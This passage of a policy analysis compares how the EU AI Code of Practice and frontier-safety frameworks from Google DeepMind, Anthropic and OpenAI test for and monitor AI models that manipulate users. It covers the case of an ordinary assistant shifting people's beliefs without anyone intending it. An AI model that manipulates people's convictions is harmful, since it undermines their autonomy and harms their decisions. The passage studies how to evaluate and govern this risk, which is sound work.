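Timing is an obstacle because the protocol would take more than 14 weeks, while the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A company could measure immediate reversals before release, but it would have to do the later follow-ups as part of the monitoring that the Code requires once a model is on the market. Suitable monitoring methods include user feedback, privacy-preserving logs and support for independent research.

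The details are still unsettled. In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, such as ones involving chatbots, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July, it discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

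Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or require the change to last. It also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so the threshold may not cover an ordinary assistant that changes people's convictions without anyone intending it. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

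Google DeepMind says it bases its manipulation tests, including those for Gemini 3 Pro, on evaluations like the flip experiments, so its published methods are the closest of any developer's to the protocol. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, criticizes the company's framework for relying on internal judgment and not making clear when outside experts would be involved.

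Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the framework covers harmful manipulation and sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against its risk categories. It is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document about what Anthropic considers best practice.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than tests before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and similar threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. That omission seems hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable tiers, although the document is a public summary and the full version may contain more. OpenAI still bases its approach to the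 most serious risks on an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports criticism that the company dropped manipulation from that policy's risk categories in April 2025.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring has merit, because lasting reversals take months to appear. But its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which have an operator investigators can look for. When someone abandons a conviction after talking alone with an ordinary assistant, there may be no operator to find. The smaller study could still show whether such reversals are more common among people who use an ordinary assistant than among people who use no AI.
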